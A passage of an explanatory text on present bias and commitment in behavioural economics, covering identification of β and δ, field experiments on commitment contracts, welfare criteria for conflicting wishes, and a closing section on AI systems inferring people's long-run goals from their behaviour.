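Outside the laboratory, economists try to estimate β from choices such as when people file a form or which brand they buy. They rarely see anyone rank menus.

The timing of a person's choices cannot by itself reveal present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who can complete a task in any period before a deadline and whose net benefit from doing it varies randomly between periods. They prove that she becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches, whatever her β. They also prove that, if she is either sophisticated or fully naive, any record showing this rise can be explained perfectly under any β and δ by some pattern of benefits. So a rush of applications in the final week is not evidence of procrastination.

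The same difficulty arises with richer data. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that for any β and δ an economist can find utilities that reproduce every choice observed. To narrow down β and δ, the economist needs a variable that changes the future value of an action without changing its value today. In their margarine example, a shopper enjoys brand A equally whatever brand B costs today, but B's price today may predict its later prices, and buying A may make her loyal to it. If B's price affects whether she buys A with A's price held fixed, she is thinking ahead.

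How strongly she responds shows how much weight she gives to the future. With only two periods, the economist can infer the product βδ, the weight she puts on the next period. With three, the economist can also see how she weighs the second period against the third while she is in the first. That comparison gives δ, and dividing βδ by δ gives β.

In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate separately. A shopper with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.76, and so does one with a β of 0.95 and a δ of 0.8. The first shopper gives the period after that a weight of 0.72 and the second gives it 0.61, but the economist has to detect this difference from its faint effect on what they buy today. Abbring and colleagues find that data of this kind can allow a precise estimate of the product of β and δ but leave each factor uncertain.

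Their method also requires the shopper to be sophisticated, meaning that she correctly foresees her own choices. The value she places on tomorrow depends on what she expects to do then, and the economist can infer a sophisticated shopper's expectations from what she later does. A naive shopper expects to make choices that she never makes, so no record of them exists. Fang and Wang had earlier claimed to identify partial naivety from women's decisions about mammograms, but Abbring and Daljord showed that the proof was incorrect.

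Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied a programme that provided insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India. Under their assumptions, the data determine the preferences of consistent and sophisticated people exactly, and narrow those of partly or fully naive people to a range. They estimated that about two-thirds of the sample had time-inconsistent preferences, and that the resulting failure to invest in nets cost households about four times the price of a net.

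Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look more directly for preference reversals and that people's willingness to restrict their own options may be a better guide to β than their ordinary purchases.

### The same behaviour from different people

Even an exact estimate of β would not settle which model is right, because several models can produce the same value. Suppose a person's choices between now and later imply a β of 0.75. She may be present-biased, or she may be Fudenberg and Levine's planner, for whom restraint brings a disutility equal to a third of the pleasure forgone. She may also be Gul and Pesendorfer's saver, whose temptation is more present-biased than her choices are. Chatterjee and Garrett show that a borrower whose patience varies at random can also make choices on a given date that fit the present-bias formula exactly.

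Any of the four models is adequate for forecasting such choices, but they make different predictions when someone is offered a savings account that she cannot withdraw from early. Suppose she would have saved anyway. The lock is then worthless to her if she is present-biased but a relief if she is tempted to spend, and she would refuse it if her patience varies.

This also weakens the argument that a person is a rational planner because her choices fit one consistent objective. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has such an objective, but a person with two parts fighting for control would choose the same menus, so the woman's choice of restaurant is equally good evidence for a single self and a divided one. Bénabou and Pycia argue that Gul and Pesendorfer removed the conflict between today's preferences and tomorrow's, but that it reappears at lunchtime between what she chooses and what tempts her.

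Toussaert uses a ban on smoking in public places to illustrate why the difference matters in practice. The ban helps smokers who are trying to quit, whether they suffer from present bias or from costly temptation. Under costly temptation, it also helps former smokers who would never have relapsed, because they no longer have to sit beside people who are smoking. Counting only the relapses prevented would miss that benefit. A higher tobacco tax would do little for these former smokers, since they have already stopped buying tobacco.

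## Whether people buy commitment as a rational planner would

The series-of-selves model, the model of costly temptation and the planner models all predict that people who foresee their lapses will want commitment and be willing to pay for it. Economists have tested this prediction by offering people restrictions whose only benefit is commitment.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies that offered people a way to commit themselves at no charge. On average, 37 per cent of people accepted a penalty for missing a goal, and 45 per cent let someone remove an option. But only 22 per cent accepted a penalty when they had to stake their own money, compared with 47 per cent when they staked money from the experimenters. People also seldom pay for the restriction. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on tedious work, 59 per cent of subjects accepted a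 free commitment, but demand fell sharply once it had even a small price.

Few businesses sell commitment on its own. Laibson looked for examples that behavioural economists had not created and found little beyond software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand.

### Why someone who foresees her lapses may decline

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, describes a woman who has one task to do and loses a sum L for each day she leaves it undone. The effort the task takes, c, varies from day to day, and she learns each day's c only when that day begins. Before the first day, she can either bind herself to do the task that day, however much effort it takes, or leave herself free to choose the day.

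Write V for the total cost she expects if she stays free. On any given day, acting costs c at once, while waiting costs L + V later, which feels like β(L + V). She therefore acts when

c ≤ β(L + V)

In Laibson's main example, β is 0.7, each day of delay costs $5 (L), and the effort cost of the task (c) is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. His equations imply that the agent acts when c is below $14.68. On average, the task then takes $7.34 of effort and she waits 1.73 days, which costs another $8.63, so her expected total cost (V) is $15.97. Committing to do the task on the first day would cost $20 on average, so she doesn't commit, even though she knows exactly how much she will procrastinate.

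Someone with no present bias would act when c was below $20 and expect a total cost of $15. The woman's procrastination therefore costs her only 97 cents. A commitment would prevent it, but would also stop her from waiting for an easier day, and being able to wait is worth much more than 97 cents.

Commitment becomes attractive, before setup costs, if the cost varies less. Suppose c always lies between $15 and $25. Staying free then costs her $23.07 on average, so binding herself to the first day saves $3.07. Laibson roughly estimates that setting up a commitment contract takes $5 in money and trouble, so she would still decline.

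Naivety reduces demand for commitment further. If her true β is 0.7 but she expects it to be 0.85, she thinks staying free will cost $20.72, so she would pay at most 72 cents to be bound. It will actually cost her about $28, because each day she puts the task off, believing she will do it soon. She has more to gain from commitment than a sophisticated woman but would pay less for it.

Laibson argues that people choose commitment only in special conditions. If so, the shortage of commitment products is weak evidence against present bias. The high take-up in experiments is harder to explain, since many of those who accepted had unpredictable weeks and only partial foresight.

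### Commitment that people do not ask for

People may also get commitment from institutions they join for other reasons. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, observes that universities impose quizzes, attendance rules and intermediate deadlines, and employers require progress reports, but neither advertises these restrictions. This is puzzling because institutions could attract students and workers who knew they needed restraint by promising it, and would seem to have no reason to provide it if they didn't know.

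Laibson's solution depends on how people choose an employer. In his model, effort e lowers a worker's utility by e²/2 at once and earns her e later. She would like her future self to choose e = 1, for a net gain of 0.5. When the time comes, she chooses e = β, so if β is 0.5, her net gain is only 0.375.

A naive worker who judges jobs by predicting her own behaviour sees no benefit in an employer who makes her work harder. A firm can even exploit her by promising high pay for effort that she expects to make but won't. If she instead judges firms by how satisfied their current workers are, the firm that requires effort e = 1 looks best, because its workers end up with a payoff of 0.5. Competition then rewards that firm for its strictness, although the firm has no reason to mention strictness to applicants who think they don't need it.

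This explains how naive people could end up with useful restrictions, but the evidence is mostly everyday observation. Deadlines also help people coordinate, and employers want effort from their staff whether or not the staff have self-control problems. Laibson expects the mechanism to work badly for pensions and health, where the consequences arrive too late to affect reports of job satisfaction. It also does little for work at home, where there is usually no employer to enforce restrictions.

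### Savers, smokers and workers

The best-known field experiment on commitment took place at a rural bank in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 current and former clients an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or a savings amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28 per cent) opened one.

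After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in a control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of what clients had held at the start. But another group had received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and the gain over that group could not be distinguished from zero. The experiment therefore shows that offering the account raised savings, but not that the lock raised them more than encouragement would have.

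Clients' results also varied widely around the average. Half of those who opened an account never added to the opening deposit, and only 6 of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within the year. However, 109 of the 110 clients whose chosen date had arrived left their money in the account, so this group showed no obvious regret about the lock.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) tested a stricter product at another Philippine bank, with 913 people from low-income areas. Half were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty if they stopped. Clients chose the penalty, which had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos and went to charity. A quarter were offered an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest served as a control group.

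Take-up was 27 per cent for the account with regular deposits and 42 per cent for the account that restricted withdrawals. The offer of regular deposits had raised average bank savings by 585 pesos by the dates people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, compared with 148 pesos for the offer of restricted withdrawals. Yet 55 per cent of the clients who agreed to regular deposits defaulted and paid a penalty, typically about a day's wage.

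Almost all clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck may explain some defaults, but random misfortunes would have left more people partway through. John suggests that many penalties were too small to work, and 80 per cent of clients had chosen the minimum. These clients would be like the woman in the exercise example, whose fine was too small to get her to the gym. Others may have overestimated their income or disagreed with their families about money, and John finds some support for both explanations.

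Giné, Karlan and Zinman found similarly mixed results when they tested a contract for smokers in the Philippines in 2010. Participants deposited money for six months and lost it to charity if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11 per cent of smokers accepted. According to John, the offer raised the proportion of people who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66 per cent of those who signed up failed the test. Those who failed lost 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had deposited 1,080. Larger stakes may have helped people quit, or people who were more likely to quit may have staked more.

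Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered data-entry workers a contract that paid less if they missed a target and no more if they met it. Workers chose it 36 per cent of the time, and it raised their output. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, found that people used their smartphones substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time. Some people clearly use commitment to change their behaviour, but that doesn't establish that they chose the right contract or understood what they were choosing.

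### Contracts to go to the gym more, and to go less

Carrera and colleagues designed an experiment to find out who takes commitment contracts and why. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, asked them to make a series of choices online, then recorded their visits for four weeks. In one choice, a member could choose to receive $80 no matter what she did, or $80 only if she visited at least 12 times. The second option could never pay more, so she had no financial reason to take it.

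The researchers also offered members $80 for visiting fewer than 12 times. Some members made similar pairs of choices for 8 and 16 visits.

| Number of visits | Took the contract to go at least this often | Took the contract to go less often | Share of those in the first column who also took the opposite contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

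The first column alone would look like strong evidence that people knew they had a self-control problem. The contract also changed behaviour. Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4 among those who hadn't.

Nobody can sensibly want to commit both to at least 12 visits and to fewer than 12, yet members who took one contract were more likely than average to take the other. Only about 4 per cent failed the attention check, and excluding them barely changed the results, so carelessness does not seem to be the explanation. Members did not simply confuse the two contracts either, since those who expected to go often rated their chances of success as high under the contract to go more and low under the contract to go less. Members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits were nearly as likely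 as others to accept the contract to go less, so people did not take contracts only because they expected to meet the terms anyway.

### How errors in valuation create demand

Carrera and colleagues suggest that people find commitment contracts hard to value and sometimes misjudge them. Even if people are as likely to overvalue a contract as to undervalue it, their errors inflate take-up when few people would benefit. Suppose that 5 per cent of people should want a contract and that everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. Nine-tenths of the 5 per cent accept, and so do a tenth of the other 95 per cent, by mistake. Take-up is then 14 per cent (4.5 plus 9.5), and most of those who accept would have been better off declining.

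Errors also explain why the same people take opposite contracts. Suppose nobody would gain from either contract. Half of the members see this and refuse both, while the other half toss a coin for each offer. A quarter of members will then take each contract, but half of those who take one will also take the other, because only members who toss a coin take any. People who like to accept offers, or who assume that a gym would offer only something worthwhile, would produce the same pattern.

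To measure self-knowledge with less distortion, the researchers asked members how often they would visit if paid a few dollars a visit, and how much the scheme was worth to them. Someone with no self-control problem who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more than that, she must also value the extra visits it will lead her to make. Errors in these valuations can go in either direction and tend to cancel out in the average, unlike errors in a yes-or-no choice.

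By this measure, members were partly aware of their self-control problem and would pay an average of $1.78 to make their future selves go to the gym once more. But they underestimated the problem, since without payment they expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks and went 7.2 times. Carrera and colleagues estimated that members' average β was 0.55 and that they expected it to be 0.84. Neither actual nor expected β was strongly related to who took the contracts.

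The estimates assume that members overestimated their visits because they underestimated their present bias. Members might instead have expected more free time, or reported what they hoped to do. The researchers tested this indirectly by showing some members a graph of their past visits and telling them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information lowered the expected β from 0.86 to 0.78 but left the estimate of the true β at 0.54. The result is more consistent with a change in members' self-knowledge than with a mistake in the model.

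The same information reduced take-up of the contracts to go more often by about 8 percentage points. The simplest models predict the opposite, because in them learning that one has a self-control problem creates demand for commitment. But a person who expects to lapse also expects to pay the penalty, which makes the contract less attractive.

Suppose a visit to the gym gives a woman later health benefits worth $10, and the cost to her on the day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12.50. On one day in five, the cost exceeds the benefit even by her own long-run standards. She can stake $2, which she gets back if she goes.

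- If she expects a β of 0.8, she predicts that the stake will make her go when the cost is below $9.60 instead of $8. The extra visits are worth 15 cents on average, but she expects to lose 46 cents in forfeited stakes.
- If she expects a β of 0.6, she predicts that she will go when the cost is below $7.20 instead of $6. The extra visits are worth 33 cents, but the expected forfeits rise to 85 cents.

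She should decline in both cases, and the contract is worse for her in the second. Carrera and colleagues prove that this holds for many patterns in how burdensome going is, provided there is at least a moderate chance that going will not be worthwhile. If people sometimes accept by mistake, and do so less often when the contract looks worse, better self-knowledge will reduce take-up.

### What the gym contracts did to the people who took them

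Carrera and colleagues judged the contracts by the long-run criterion, which evaluates a person's life without her present bias. On average, members who took the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits lost the equivalent of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51. The losses came from forfeits. Of the members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35 per cent missed the target and gave up $80.

The researchers also calculated the effect on everyone, including whoever keeps the forfeited money. By that measure, offering the 12-visit contract produced a gain of $1.21 per member. Paying every member $1.90 a visit would have raised average attendance by the same amount and produced a gain of $4.39.

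The payment does better because it spreads the extra visits over all members and all four weeks. The contract affects only those who take it, and they tend to put off their visits until near the deadline, when they may have to go on days that don't suit them.

These figures are for one gym and one size of payment. A contract with a lower target or a smaller forfeit might do less harm, and people might think harder if more of their own money were at stake. Still, the result shows that a contract isn't necessarily good for people just because many of them choose it and it changes their behaviour in the direction they wanted.

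### Borrowers who turn down a cheaper arrangement

The opposite mistake, refusing a restriction that would help, is harder to study because researchers can't normally see what would have happened to those who refused if they had accepted. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, found a way to see this for about 4,500 customers of a Mexico City pawnshop lender. A customer leaves gold as security for a loan and can usually repay whenever she likes within three months. If she fails to repay in full, she loses the gold and whatever she has already paid. Customers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 per cent on average, but 44 per cent of loans ended in default.

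The researchers gave some customers the usual loan and required others to repay in three monthly instalments, with a late fee of 2 per cent of the instalment. A third group could choose between the two. Only 11 per cent of that group chose instalments, although requiring instalments cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the average cost of borrowing by 19 per cent.

One group had to use instalments and the other could choose. If being offered a choice has no effect of its own, the groups' average costs differ only because of the 89 per cent who would have refused instalments, so dividing the difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on those people. DiTraglia and colleagues found that instalments saved them 192 pesos on average, or 6.8 per cent of the loan. There was no sign that the customers who chose instalments gained the most.

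A planner might accept a higher cost for flexibility, as the woman in Laibson's model does. But the savings remained after allowing for travel, the sentimental value of the gold and the usefulness of cash in hand. Impatience alone could explain the refusals only if the customers had yearly discount rates above 1,000 per cent.

Survey measures of present bias and overconfidence did not predict who chose instalments either. Survey questions measure present bias poorly, however, so it may still have played a part. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that customers did not expect to default and so saw no need for protection against it, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause.

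The case also limits Laibson's argument about hidden commitment. Competition can encourage employers to make their workers more productive, but a pawnshop has little reason to help its customers repay. This lender makes about 43 per cent of the loan when a customer defaults, but only 22.5 per cent in interest when she repays on the last day. Instalments would reduce its profit per customer by an estimated 12 to 19 per cent.

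### Sophisticated, partly naive or confused

A fully sophisticated person should accept a contract only if she expects it to be worth the risk, and she should seldom fail unless something unforeseen happens. Some people behave this way. In Ashraf and colleagues' study, women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account, though the study found no clear effect among men. John found that people who seemed aware of their present bias were less likely to take the contract with penalties, and less likely to default if they took it. They appear to have recognised that the penalties were often too weak for them.

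Partial naivety fits more of the evidence. It explains why savers chose penalties that didn't work, why gym members expected to go far more often than they did, and possibly why pawnshop customers refused help. It also allows for two kinds of mistake. Some people buy a contract that is too weak, while others, who hardly notice their bias, buy none.

The rational-planner model cannot explain why the same person would take both a contract to go to the gym more and a contract to go less. People who do this must be confused about the contracts or in the habit of saying yes. People can also be too pessimistic about themselves. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) paid students to alphabetize long lists of words and let some of them set their own binding deadlines. Many did, but the deadlines did not raise the number of tasks they completed.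 When students had three tasks to do, those who seemed present-biased managed about as well as the others even without deadlines. They seem to have underestimated their self-control but overestimated their ability to keep going after a failed attempt.

Most people in these studies therefore seem to be partly naive, and many also misjudge the contracts, whereas a rational planner would foresee her lapses and manage them well. These two errors also make it hard to learn about a person from a single decision. In a 2019 experiment on food, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found that the people whose choices were least consistent over time were the least likely to want commitment. Ashraf and colleagues found the reverse among the women in their study.

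People's choices about commitment may become more informative with experience. Among Kaur and colleagues' data-entry workers, those who were more inconsistent over time were more likely to choose the contract with a penalty, but only after they had used such contracts repeatedly. Someone who asks to renew a commitment after keeping it for a month gives better evidence that she wants it than someone who accepts one for the first time.

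## Which of a person's conflicting wishes should count

On Monday a smoker asks a friend to make sure she gets no cigarettes on Friday night. On Friday she asks him for one. A model with the right β predicts both requests, but the friend can't use it to decide which to grant. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain that a utility function only restates the choices an economist used to construct it, so it cannot settle a conflict between those choices.

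Judging a person's welfare requires a further assumption even when her wishes do not conflict. Chatterjee and Garrett's borrower has consistent preferences, but if she overestimates how patient she will be, her contract looks better under her own forecasts than under accurate ones. Chatterjee and Garrett judge the contract by the lenders' forecasts, reasoning that a firm with many similar customers can predict their behavior better than any one of them can.

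Suppose the smoker's β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. A cigarette would give her 4 units of pleasure on Friday, but it would start her smoking again and leave her later health worth 4 instead of 10. The last row of the table shows what would happen if her friend could offer her nicotine gum instead.

| | Pleasure on Friday | Later health | Value to her on Monday | Value to her on Friday | Value with β set to 1 |
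|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gum | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 11 |

### Four ways to judge the ban

The long-run criterion uses the last column. It counts Friday's pleasure in full but gives it no extra weight for being immediate. By this criterion, the ban makes the smoker 2 units better off. Carrera and colleagues used the same criterion when they found that gym contracts harmed the people who took them.

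Under a more cautious criterion, each self counts as a separate person, and a change is an improvement only if every self gains. The ban fails this test because the smoker's Friday self loses, and lifting the ban fails because her Monday self loses. Replacing the cigarette with gum passes because her Monday, Friday and later selves all gain. But giving her gum instead of nothing fails because the gum slightly harms her later self, who doesn't care about past pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel point out that giving every self a veto causes trouble even for someone with no present bias. No change to a plan to save everything for the last day of life would count as an improvement, because any change would leave the last self with less.

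Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule based only on choices. Option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that the economist accepts as relevant. They prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. The rule ranks neither of the smoker's options above the other, because she chooses no cigarette on Monday and the cigarette on Friday.

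The rule doesn't even rank gum above the cigarette, although all her selves prefer gum. Suppose that on Monday she must either commit to one cigarette on Friday or leave herself a choice between gum and a binge, which would bring 6.6 units of pleasure on Friday and ruin her later health completely. On Friday she would prefer the binge to the gum, by 6.6 to 6.5. She foresees this on Monday, when the binge is worth only 3.3 to her, so she chooses the cigarette, worth 4, even though gum was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that plan x beats plan y for a present-biased person only if x, with every period's delay discounted by βδ, is worth more than y is worth to her on the first day. Here the gum is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25 when discounted this way, which is less than the cigarette's 4.

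Gul and Pesendorfer's menu utility does give a single answer, because it describes one person whose preferences never change. Suppose the last column of the table is her commitment ranking, and the temptation value is 3 for the cigarette and 0 for having nothing. If both options are available, she smokes, since 8 + 3 exceeds 10, and her evening is worth 8. With the ban it is worth 10, so she gains 2 units, the same as under the long-run criterion.

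The two criteria give different results when resisting takes effort. If the temptation value were only 1, she would refuse the cigarette but lose 1 unit in resisting it. The ban would spare her that strain, which Toussaert's experiment suggests is real. The long-run criterion, applied to a series of selves, doesn't count the strain.

The disagreement also affects how the friend should help. Suppose the temptation value is 3 again and the friend leaves the cigarettes on the table but talks her out of smoking. By the long-run criterion, she gains 2 units. By menu utility, her evening is worth 10 − 3 = 7, less than the 8 she would get by smoking, so he should either hide the cigarettes or say nothing.

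### The case for the long-run view

Ericson and Laibson report that economists usually defend the long-run criterion by saying that it uses the preferences that persist. The smoker gives Friday's pleasure and her later health equal weight on every day before Friday, and gives the pleasure double weight only on Friday.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that counting a person's selves can settle which of their wishes should take priority. If an economist counts a smoker's days, the long-run view has a clear majority. If the economist counts only the occasions when the smoker makes a decision, the short-run view may have the majority, because most decisions about smoking arise when a cigarette is at hand. Counting may also favor the wrong view, since a person may judge best in an unusual situation.

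They offer a better argument for some decisions. Suppose an economist ignores decisions that people make in stages and counts only those that settle a whole plan at once. The best plan for someone dividing her wealth over a lifetime is then the one she would choose on the first day. Her later selves cannot choose a plan with different spending on day 1 instead, because day 1 is over by then. If the first day is short, her choice is very close to what the long-run criterion recommends. This doesn't help the smoker, whose options differ only from Friday onwards, because her Friday self can still choose between them and disagrees with her Monday self.

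Evidence about how the smoker makes her choice on Friday could help decide which wish should count. Bernheim and Rangel would let an economist discard a choice if the person misunderstood her options. For example, some American visitors to Britain look left, step into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel extend this reasoning to addiction because they think cues linked to a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. If the smell of smoke at a party prompts the smoker's request, an economist who accepts their account can discard it and count only Monday's request for a ban. This reasoning requires evidence of a malfunction, so it does not apply to everyone who takes a nap instead of exercising.

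Laws may also give some evidence of what people think is good for them. Ericson and Laibson note that voters seem to want policies that restrain present-focused behaviour, such as compulsory saving for retirement. But people foresee others' lapses better than their own, so a voter may support such laws to restrain someone else.

### What distance can hide

A person who chooses in advance is free of the craving, but may misjudge it for that reason. Bernheim and Rangel describe the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. In Read and van Leeuwen's study, workers who ordered the next week's snack while hungry chose less healthily. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, suggest that this was because being hungry made it easier to imagine being hungry later.

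A smoker with no craving on Monday may likewise underestimate how strong it will be on Friday. Suppose going without a cigarette would cause her 3 units of distress that she fails to foresee. Abstaining is then worth 7 and smoking is worth 8, so smoking is better even by the long-run criterion. On Friday, the craving may also lead her to make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how much she will enjoy smoking or how long the distress will last. Setting β to 1 removes the extra weight on the present, but an economist still has to decide which of her estimates to use.

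The friend also cannot avoid the problem by asking her which request should count, because he would have to ask before Friday, and her answer would be another judgment made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel see no compelling reason, based on choice alone, to give such answers special authority.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can avoid paternalism when people's choices do not fit a single set of preferences. Purification appeals to economists who dislike paternalism because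 it seems to offer a way to do this, since it is meant to serve each person's own judgment.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell distorts choices, but they assume, without support from that psychology, that the shell contains a rational agent with coherent preferences.

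In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that one already owns a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and the students may have had no true valuation to distort. Similarly, the time of day at which someone orders a snack is no reason to change the order, but this doesn't make choosing an apple more rational than choosing a Mars bar.

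Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, where the cheaper option is better whatever the customer thinks. They contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about what is good for the child, but the child makes no error in wanting chocolate.

Preference purification tries to work out what a person would choose without mistakes or lapses of self-control. A smoker who wishes on Monday to abstain but wants a cigarette on Friday is a hard case for this method, because she knows on Friday what the cigarette will do to her. An economist who says she would abstain if she had complete self-control has already assumed that self-control means acting on Monday's wish.

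One reply is to define welfare without an inner agent. Several years before the critique, Bernheim argued in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that economists should define welfare by choice and not by well-being or underlying objectives. In his view, inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual problems. When he and Rangel call a choice a mistake, they mean that the person misunderstood her options, so they need no theory of what she truly wants. But their rule often gives no answer, and it gives the smoker's friend none if economists discard no choices.

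Hausman defended purification as a way to measure welfare, though he has serious reservations about using nudges as policy. He replied to the critique by Infante and colleagues, who acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this account, purified preferences are a coherent version of what she already wants, and they don't require a rational agent inside her to produce them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone doesn't settle which of the smoker's wishes should count, because she could become consistent by giving up either her wish for the ban or her wish for the cigarette.

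### When the planner is too strict

Another possibility is to consider evidence other than choices, such as what people later regret. If they regretted only their indulgences, that would support giving authority to their far-sighted wishes.

Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia* suggests that guilt about indulgence fades with time, while the feeling of having missed out persists. In one study, 63 travellers and park visitors recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, and rated their present regret from 1 to 7. Among people who had chosen work, average regret was 2.0 if the choice was a week old and 3.4 if it was at least five years old. Among people who had chosen pleasure, the averages were 2.2 and 1.4. In another study, students thinking about last week's winter break mostly wished they had worked and saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's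 break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Alumni looking back forty years also regretted their restraint more than their indulgence.

These samples were small, and Keinan and Kivetz did not follow the same people over time. Hindsight can also mislead. A graduate may remember the trip she didn't take but forget that going would have made her fail an exam. Late regret is therefore no more certain to be right than Friday's craving, but it shows that people do not always side with the stricter wish in the end.

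Choosing further in advance does not always favour restraint either. In Kivetz and Simonson's *Self-Control for the Righteous* (2002), some subjects chose treats over cash so that they could not spend the money on necessities. Kivetz and Simonson also tested whether delay affects such choices. They asked women entering a real lottery whether, if they won, they would prefer $85 in cash or a spa treatment worth up to $80. When the draw was a week away, 18 per cent chose the treatment, compared with 36 per cent when it was 14 weeks away. Delay made no statistically reliable difference when the prizes were hypothetical, so the evidence for its effect comes mainly from the one real lottery.

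If choices made in advance deserve authority, then so does a woman's choice to commit herself to a massage. A defender of the long-run criterion can accept this, because the criterion does not favour restraint for its own sake. By that criterion, Bénabou and Tirole's strong-willed woman, who keeps her rule even under great strain, should make an exception. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, likewise question whether researchers should equate self-control with giving up pleasure.

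The harder problem is deciding which feelings count. Suppose a weekend away is worth 8 units to a woman and saving the money is worth 6, but booking the trip would cause her 3 units of guilt. She saves the money. If guilt counts as a real harm, the trip is worth only 5 units and she has chosen well, but if it is a distortion, she has lost 2 units. An economist who dismisses the smoker's craving as a distortion but treats this woman's guilt as a real harm has favoured restraint before looking at either case.

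Facts about the particular choice can sometimes settle which wish should count. Keinan and Kivetz expect long-time smokers who develop a fatal disease to regret smoking, and Bernheim and Rangel's account of addiction gives a reason to distrust a request triggered by a cue. The smoker's friend therefore has better grounds for enforcing Monday's ban than for holding a student to a plan to work through the winter break.

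## Whether an AI system can infer long-run goals from weak-willed behaviour

The smoker's friend heard both of her requests, but an AI system that acts for her may have only a record of what she did. An AI system's principal is the person or body it acts for. Belova and colleagues use the word for Alice, who steers a present-biased engineer, but an AI system's principal may herself be the one who lapses. If she smokes every evening and wishes she didn't, a system that infers her goals from what she does in the evenings will help her to smoke.

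### Recent tests

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Tempo on 14 people for a week. Tempo took screenshots of their computers, and a language model grouped what they were doing into actions, then activities, then long-term pursuits. The same behaviour can serve different pursuits. Someone who looks up schools in another city may want a stable home for her family, or may want to leave a town where she no longer belongs. Participants therefore first answered twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities, though they did not have to name their goals.

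After the week, participants rated about 80 per cent of the pursuits on Tempo's list as accurate, and a version without the twelve answers did just as well. But the answers raised the share that participants thought reflected their priorities, rather than just what they happened to do, from 73 to 87 per cent. A third version had neither the answers nor the intermediate steps, and one participant complained that it listed activities unrelated to any goal, such as watching YouTube.

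The answers also led to some confident errors, such as inferring a career change that one participant was not making. The researchers recruited people by word of mouth and at their own university, and a week is too short to show whether the pursuits last. People may also too readily accept a flattering account of themselves, such as "pursuing a sense of purpose through civic contribution", which was on one participant's list.

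Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on video sites and social media, usually learn from what people watch and for how long. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that people's regret after using social media had a correlation of only 0.20 with session length, but 0.48 with how far they thought they had overrun their intended time. People reported both the regret and the overrun themselves, so a bad mood could have raised both. Still, a system that records only session length would miss most of what people regretted.

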